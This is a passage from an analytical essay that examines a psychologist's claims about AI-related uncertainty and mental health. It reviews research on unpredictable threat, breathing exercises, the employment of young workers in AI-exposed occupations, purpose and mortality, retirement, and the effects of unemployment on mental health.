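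Another explanation is that unpredictable dangers leave no time when people can feel safe. *Temporally Unpredictable Sounds Exert a Context-Dependent Influence on Evaluation of Unrelated Images* describes the argument that animals prefer predictable events because they want longer periods of safety, not because they dislike uncertainty itself. If that is right, people may find AI stressful because nobody can tell them that their jobs are safe, even if they could happily live with many other uncertainties about the future.

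### Why some people mind more than others

Two accountants may agree that there is a 5% chance AI will take their jobs, yet only one of them lies awake worrying about it. Psychologists call this difference intolerance of uncertainty and measure it with questionnaires. Grupe and Nitschke define it as an inability to accept that something bad may happen, however unlikely. They report high scores among people with generalised anxiety disorder (persistent worry that is hard to control), social anxiety disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression. More recently, *Transdiagnostic physiological correlates of unpredictable threat anticipation* describes the link with anxiety-related disorders as consistent across studies.

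The trait is less consistently related to responses in the brain and body. *Intolerance of uncertainty is associated with heightened responding in the prefrontal cortex* reports that people with high scores had stronger responses at the front of the brain when a signal warned of an uncertain shock. But in the snake game, de Berker and colleagues found that people with higher scores had narrower pupils, whereas a stronger stress response would widen them. *Towards a model of uncertainty distress in the context of Coronavirus (COVID-19)* cites a review that also found mixed results for startle responses. A high score may therefore reflect how a person thinks about uncertainty more than how strongly their body reacts to it.

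This trait also makes it hard to tell from surveys whether AI has made people anxious. People who dislike uncertainty may worry more about AI, but they may have worried just as much about other things before ChatGPT existed. A real threat to their jobs could also raise both their scores for this trait and their worry about AI. Researchers could learn more by measuring employees' anxiety before and after their firms adopt AI, or by randomly assigning people to receive vague or precise forecasts about their occupation and comparing their anxiety afterwards.

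### Where the snake comparison fails

Pearson's comparison combines fear and anxiety, which researchers usually separate. Grupe and Nitschke use "fear" for the response to an immediate danger, such as a snake at an animal's feet, which makes the animal fight or flee. They use "anxiety" for the response to a distant or unclear danger, which makes animals hold back and check for risks, often for much longer. An unpredictable career is a source of anxiety by this definition. A student can be on edge about it for months without being in the fight-or-flight state that Pearson describes.

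His emphasis on the amygdala is also doubtful. LeDoux and Pine (2016), in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, argue that the amygdala detects threats and organises the body's defences but does not produce the feeling of fear. They think the feeling arises in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. People with damaged amygdalas can still feel fear and panic. A threatening picture can also activate the amygdala even when it is shown too briefly for viewers to notice it or feel afraid. So more amygdala activity during irregular beeps does not show that the listeners were frightened.

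Other researchers strongly disagree with this division between feelings and bodily responses, and one critique is titled *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*. Another, *The Danger of LeDoux and Pine's Two-System Framework for Fear*, objects that studies of behaviour and bodily responses have helped predict which treatments work, and that psychiatrists would lose valuable knowledge from animal research if they accepted the division.

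A larger experiment tested the amygdala's role in a way that didn't depend on settling that dispute. Didier, Grogans and colleagues (2025), in *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala*, scanned 295 adults as they waited for an electric shock that came with a disturbing picture and sound. Sometimes the participants watched a countdown. Other times the numbers appeared in random order and the wait lasted from about 9 to 30 seconds, so they knew the shock was coming but not when. They felt more fear and anxiety during the unpredictable waits, a fairly large difference of 0.72 standard deviations, and their skin responses were stronger too. The part of the amygdala that the researchers examined responded about equally to both kinds of wait, while several regions towards the front of the brain responded more to the unpredictable kind.

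An average over the whole wait can miss differences in timing, and *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments* reports such differences between certain and uncertain threats. Even so, Pearson's claim that uncertainty makes a threat feel worse has better evidence than his claim that the amygdala is the reason.

Pearson points out that uncertainty can also be enjoyable. People pay for roller coasters, frightening films and restaurant meals whose courses are a surprise. *Temporally Unpredictable Sounds* notes that animals avoid unpredictable surroundings when rewards are rare but can prefer them when rewards are frequent. This makes "all animals get triggered by uncertainty" too broad, and suggests that the effect of uncertainty depends heavily on what an animal stands to gain or lose. Grupe and Nitschke also cite evidence that overestimating how bad an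 event would be contributes more to anxious people's anxiety than overestimating how likely it is. A government might therefore reduce anxiety about AI without making the future more predictable, for example by guaranteeing people an income while they retrain.

The biggest difference between these experiments and Pearson's subject is time. The participants waited seconds for a brief shock that they could not prevent. A law student may wait years to learn whether she will find work, and no single moment may settle the question, but she can change course in the meantime. De Berker and colleagues warn that long-term stress may work differently from the short-term stress they measured. They also found that players who reported more stress in their daily lives acted as if the game were less stable, with a correlation of 0.39. Daily stress and a sense of instability may therefore be connected,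 but living with uncertainty could have made those players stressed, or stress could have made the world seem less stable to them.

### Reframing and breathing exercises

Pearson advises people to expose themselves to a little uncertainty each day and practise treating the discomfort as excitement, a technique psychologists call cognitive reframing. He says the brain responds similarly to frightening and exciting uncertainty, and that the main difference is the story people tell themselves. This is compatible with LeDoux and Pine's view that a feeling depends on how people interpret their situation and the signals from their bodies.

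Reframing also has some experimental support. Alison Wood Brooks of Harvard Business School reported in 2014 that people who treated their nerves as excitement before tasks such as public speaking felt more excited and performed better than people who tried to calm down. But a speech lasts only minutes, and a burst of energy can improve it. Excitement is harder to sustain through three years of doubt about a career, and it could do harm if it stops someone making a backup plan.

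Daily exposure resembles an established treatment for anxiety disorders, in which patients face what they fear. According to Grupe and Nitschke, the treatment works because patients learn that their predictions were wrong. Ordering an unfamiliar meal may be good practice in tolerating surprise, but it will not teach the accountant anything about her job. She would learn more by trying the AI system or asking her manager about it, and the trial use in Pearson's national plan could help for the same reason. But if she finds that the system can do most of her work, the exposure will confirm her fear.

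For moments of acute stress, Pearson recommends box breathing: breathing in, holding, breathing out and holding again for about four seconds each. *Breathwork for Chronic Stress and Mental Health* describes a randomised trial, run remotely over four weeks, that compared breathing techniques with mindfulness and reported better mood and less anxiety. The participants recorded the results themselves each day, so expecting to feel better after weeks of exercises may have influenced what they recorded.

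Laboratory results are mixed. *The International Performance, Resilience and Efficiency Program Protocol* summarises a study of 30 officer cadets and students in which box breathing lowered heart rate during and after a demanding mental task. However, those who used it did worse on the task than those who breathed out slowly, and the paper warns that counting breaths takes up attention. Pearson sees that as an advantage because counting stops the mind from wandering. He may be right when someone is lying awake at night, but counting would be less helpful during a job interview.

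Slow breathing can even feel unpleasant at first. In *Emotional Intelligence Training*, 61 people spent five minutes breathing slowly and, for comparison, five minutes resting. Slow breathing improved a heart measure associated with regulating emotion, but participants felt more stressed afterwards, perhaps because they were short of breath. Longer practice may help. In an eight-week trial, *The Effect of Diaphragmatic Breathing on Attention, Negative Affect and Stress*, negative mood fell among people who trained in deep breathing. Their cortisol also fell, but not by reliably more than in the comparison group. *Breathe with the Waves (BWW)* reports that no study has established the minimum time needed for box breathing to reduce stress.

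Breathing exercises are inexpensive, and people who find them calming have good reason to use them. But they don't address the source of the uncertainty, which employers often can. A firm that tells staff which jobs it is reviewing and when it will decide removes some of the uncertainty that people in these experiments found stressful. Staff who then lose their jobs will still need money and new work, but they will have had time to look for both.

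## Is AI-driven change harming mental health?

Mass redundancy would be a far bigger shock than anything in a laboratory, but it has not happened so far in the United States, which has some of the most detailed data. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected it to gain more than 90,000. But new weekly claims for unemployment benefits had just fallen to 181,000, the lowest since 1969 (Marketplace, *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow*, 2026).

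Few American workers say they have lost a job because of AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while about 9% said AI had helped them win a promotion or otherwise advance. The survey may miss some job losses, because people do not always know why an employer let them go, and it cannot count jobs that employers never advertised.

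### Fewer first jobs

The best evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how far AI could do or speed up the work. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11%. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would have been well above its actual level:

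0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, a shortfall of 19%

The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable shortfall. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not say that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll records than in national surveys. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) put more weight on interest rates. Using unemployment insurance records, they found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and followed the central bank's interest rate. Once they accounted for that rate, the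 period after the release explained almost nothing more about the risk.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap for young workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The two teams also measure different people, since a graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance. Frank and his colleagues therefore also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards were entering jobs exposed to AI at lower rates before ChatGPT was released. AI may have worsened a decline that began for other reasons.

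Fewer jobs in exposed occupations need not mean more unemployed graduates, because some graduates find other work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

In March 2026 Pearson told ABC that graduate jobs were shrinking and graduate unemployment had begun to rise. There is good evidence for the first claim in occupations exposed to AI, but Fairlie and Wu's results are evidence against a large rise in unemployment since then. The students who queued to ask him whether to start a degree had reason to expect a harder search for a first job, but not to assume that there would be no job to find. Frank and his colleagues found that graduates spent less time looking for work after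 ChatGPT's release if their courses had taught more of the skills that language models have.

Layoffs may not stay low. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that economists at Goldman Sachs expect few layoffs for another year, but think AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers. They expect most of the losses to come in recessions, because routine jobs, such as clerical work, declined in steps during past downturns. Hiring is already weak. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, though high interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap.

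### Losing a job and fearing for one

If large job losses come, they will probably harm mental health. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined the results of more than 300 studies. On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. The difference was larger in countries with weak unemployment benefits and smaller among white-collar workers, the group most exposed to AI.

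Some of this difference could arise because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs. To check, Paul and Moser looked at studies that followed the same people over time, and at factory closures, which put everyone out of work regardless of their health. They concluded that unemployment causes distress, and that poor mental health has a real but weak effect on who loses or finds a job.

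Individual closure studies are less consistent. In 2011 the economist Hendrik Schmitz found that unemployment after plant closures in Germany did not damage mental health. Two years later, using the same national survey but different methods, Jan Marcus found that it did, and that the partners of people who lost their jobs suffered almost as much. Older closure studies often had small samples and followed people only briefly, so they provide little evidence about lasting harm.

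Research on job insecurity supports Pearson's view that uncertainty harms even people who keep their jobs. In studies that followed workers over time, people who feared losing their jobs were at least as likely to develop depressive symptoms as unemployed people. But anxious people may judge their jobs to be less secure than they are, which would make the effect look larger than it is. Still, if insecurity does harm people, AI could damage the mental health of many more workers than it puts out of work.

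People who lose their jobs lose more than money. The Institute for Work & Health's *Unemployment and mental health* describes a 1933 study of Marienthal, an Austrian town where almost everyone with a job lost it when the factory closed. Residents had more time to read, but they borrowed far fewer library books. Marie Jahoda, one of the researchers, later argued that a job also gives people a timetable, contact with other people, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Pearson's objection to a universal basic income is similar to her argument. However, Marienthal's families were also very poor, so the study cannot show how they would have lived on a decent income.

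### The 140% figure

To support that objection, Pearson told ABC that studies link having a purpose to a drop in deaths from all causes of "about 140%". Deaths cannot fall by more than 100%. He then rephrased the claim, saying that people who lack purpose are about 140% more likely to die, which is close to a real finding.

He named no study, but Alimujiang, Wiensch and colleagues (2019) reported a matching figure in *Association Between Life Purpose and Mortality Among US Adults*. They studied 6,985 Americans over 50 who had answered seven questions about purpose in 2006, and counted deaths over the next four years. After adjusting for age, health, habits and mood, they calculated a hazard ratio of 2.43 between the people with the lowest and highest scores. This means the rate of deaths among those still alive was 143% higher for the low scorers, or equivalently 59% lower for the high scorers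 (1 ÷ 2.43 is about 0.41).

The comparison is between two small groups at the extremes, the 300 people in the lowest group and the 422 in the highest, who all gave the most purposeful answer to every question. Only 17 of the 422 died, so the ratio is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.57 to 3.75. People who scored just below the maximum did not have a reliably higher death rate than those at the top. The figure is therefore weak evidence about someone whose sense of purpose slips from strong to moderate after a career change.

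Illness may also lower people's sense of purpose, rather than low purpose causing illness. Someone with advanced cancer may well disagree with the questionnaire statement "I enjoy making plans for the future and working to make them a reality". Alimujiang and her colleagues adjusted for whether people had any chronic disease, but that treats mild high blood pressure and advanced cancer alike. When they looked only at people without a chronic disease, the fully adjusted ratio fell to 1.41, with an interval from 0.59 to 3.39, which is consistent with no difference.

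In *The importance of baseline health in linking life purpose to longevity*, Sias and Turtle (2026) reanalyzed the same survey with better measures of health. They counted each disease separately and added lung function, grip strength and physical limitations. They also followed deaths for twelve years, so they could exclude people who were already close to death in 2006.

| Health measures used | Years after the questionnaire | Hazard ratio, lowest against highest purpose (95% interval) |
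|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1–4 | 2.59 (1.43–4.68) |
| Better | 1–4 | 1.77 (0.97–3.22) |
| Better | 5–8 | 1.20 (0.66–2.20) |
| Better | 9–12 | 0.75 (0.42–1.32) |

If a lack of purpose shortened lives in its own right, the difference should have remained after better measurement. Sias and Turtle note that purpose might keep people healthy, in which case adjusting for health would hide its benefit. They cannot rule that out, but it does not easily explain why the association disappears after a few years while grip strength and lung function continue to predict deaths. Purpose may still matter a great deal to how people feel, but the 140% figure is poor evidence that losing it shortens their lives.

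### Is retirement bad for health?

Pearson uses retirement as his model for a world without work and calls it "really bad for your health". In *Joel Pearson on putting human first, 5 rules for intuition*, he said people are more likely to fall ill and die after they retire. But poor health is a common reason for retiring, so a simple comparison of retired and working people exaggerates the harm. Economists avoid this problem by studying changes in pension and benefit rules that lead some people to stop work earlier than others for reasons unrelated to health.

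Studies have found mixed effects of retirement on health. Andreas Kuhn and colleagues reported in 2010 that, among Austrian manual workers, each extra year of early retirement raised men's risk of dying before 67 by 2.4 percentage points, but they found no such effect for women. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found in 2018 that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, when they can first claim a state pension. In the Netherlands, Hans Bloemen and colleagues found in 2017 that a temporary early retirement offer to civil servants reduced men's risk of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points. Peter Eibich's 2015 study of Germany found that retirement improved mental health, partly because people slept and exercised more and escaped stressful work.

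Retirement can therefore help or harm, perhaps depending on the job people leave and what they do next. Another German finding is harder for Pearson to explain. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported in 2014 that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with life when they officially retired, even though they were already out of work. This suggests that part of the pain of unemployment is the shame of not doing what society expects, which might fade if hardly anyone had a job.

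Even so, governments have reason to avoid the experiment. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, shares Pearson's doubts about relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would instead spend revenue from AI on new jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. These jobs would offer work to people who don't want to run the small ventures Pearson recommends.

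### Worry and illness

Worry about AI is common. Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* cites an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans feared permanent job losses from AI. Fewer expect AI to hurt their own prospects. In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2025, 32% of workers thought AI would leave them with fewer job opportunities in the long run.

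Neither number measures mental illness. To diagnose generalised anxiety disorder, a clinician looks for excessive worry on most days for at least six months, severe enough to cause serious distress or disrupt daily life. Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may rarely think about it.

Mary Alvord, a psychologist near Washington, told Scientific American's *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise* that clients of all ages had brought up AI in therapy, with fears ranging from lost jobs to human obsolescence. Her account shows that the distress exists but not how common it is. In the same article, Kat Lyons, an animation artist afraid of losing a career to image generators, said union work was crucial to feeling more secure. This fits Pearson's view that people cope better when they have some control.

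In a 2023 survey by the American Psychological Association, 64% of workers who worried that AI would make some or all of their duties obsolete usually felt tense or stressed at work, compared with 38% of those who did not worry. But a stressful job could also make people worry about AI, and some people worry more in general.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing workers by occupation rather than by opinion. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, Konig and Stella, 2025) used German survey data from repeated interviews with the same people between 2000 and 2020. Before AI became widespread, wellbeing followed similar trends in exposed and unexposed occupations, so later differences are easier to attribute to AI. The paper found no sizeable harm to exposed workers' wellbeing or mental health. Their physical health seemed to improve, perhaps because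 their jobs became less strenuous.

This study has the strongest design among the studies of AI and wellbeing, but its data end two years before ChatGPT, when few office workers had reason to think a computer could write their reports. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers* links AI with better mental health in China, partly through improved working conditions, but its data also predate ChatGPT and come from a single wave of interviews in 2018.

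*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees across the European Union, reports somewhat lower financial security and life satisfaction among workers with more exposure to AI, automated task allocation and automated tracking. The association was weak, however, and the data did not support the explanation closest to Pearson's, that AI strains workers by making them feel threatened. The exposures studied also included being tracked by software, which is a different experience from wondering whether one's profession will survive.

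AI can wear people down without threatening their jobs. ABC described a study in which two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, spent more than eight months observing an American technology company with about 200 employees. AI helped the staff work faster and take on more, but their hours also grew, and some showed signs of burnout.

### The pandemic as a comparison

The COVID-19 pandemic exposed almost everyone to sudden, unwanted and unpredictable change, so it offers a rough test of Pearson's idea of an "uncertainty pandemic". In an early analysis published in 2021, a team led by Damian Santomauro estimated that COVID-19 had added 76 million cases of anxiety disorder worldwide in 2020, a rise of about 26%.

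Studies that followed the same people from before the pandemic found much smaller changes. Ying Sun, Brett Thombs and colleagues combined 134 such groups in 2023. In the general population, anxiety symptoms rose by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and depressive symptoms by 0.12. Women fared somewhat worse than average.

The two results conflict less than they seem, because a small average change can push many people over the threshold for a disorder. Suppose anxiety scores follow a bell curve and 5% of people start above the threshold. A rise of 0.05 standard deviations would lift that share to about 5.5%, or a tenth more cases. A rise of 0.13, the top of the researchers' confidence interval, would increase the number of cases by about 30%. Most people coped, but the reviews do not rule out a serious increase in illness among those who were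 already close to it.

AI-driven change might be easier or harder to bear than the pandemic was. It has not confined people to their homes or filled hospitals. But during the pandemic, many governments paid wages while businesses were closed, and most people expected normal life to return. A translator or illustrator whose clients have switched to AI has no similar wage support or expectation that the work will come back.

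### Pearson's spiral

Pearson's unpublished model links unemployment with anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and substance abuse in a spiral. Someone who starts drinking heavily after losing a job, for example, will find it harder to get the next one. He told ABC in March 2026 that the speed of job losses made a big difference, and that he had not found an unemployment rate at which recovery became impossible. He also said that the aim was to show that these problems can cascade, not to produce accurate numbers.

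Whether they do depends on how strongly each problem affects the others. The following illustration has only two variables and is not Pearson's model. Suppose that each unit of unemployment adds d units of distress, and each unit of distress adds b units of unemployment. One unit of new unemployment then leads to another bd units, which lead to (bd)² more, and so on. If bd is less than 1, the total is:

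1 + bd + (bd)² + (bd)³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − bd)

| Combined strength of the links, bd | Shock multiplied by | Final rise from an initial 4-point rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 points |
| 0.81 | about 5.3 | about 21 points |
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 points |

As bd approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit. A modest error in measuring the links can therefore change the predicted outcome from a mild recession to a catastrophe, which is a good reason for Pearson's caution about his numbers.

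Paul and Moser's figures allow a rough estimate. If unemployment causes the whole difference between 16% and 34%, then 100 more unemployed people would mean 18 more people with psychological problems, so d is 0.18. Even if each of those 18 cases led to another lost job, bd would be 0.18 and the multiplier only about 1.22. The true multiplier for this route is probably lower, since poor mental health has only a weak effect on who loses or finds work.

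A runaway spiral would need other effects to drive it. For instance, frightened workers who still have their jobs might cut their spending, which could put shop and restaurant staff out of work. Partners' distress would also add to the total. Pearson's model would be more useful if he published it with an estimate for each of these effects, because governments can weaken them. Unemployment benefits keep households spending, and Paul and Moser found that support programmes reduced distress by about a third of a standard deviation among people who remained unemployed.
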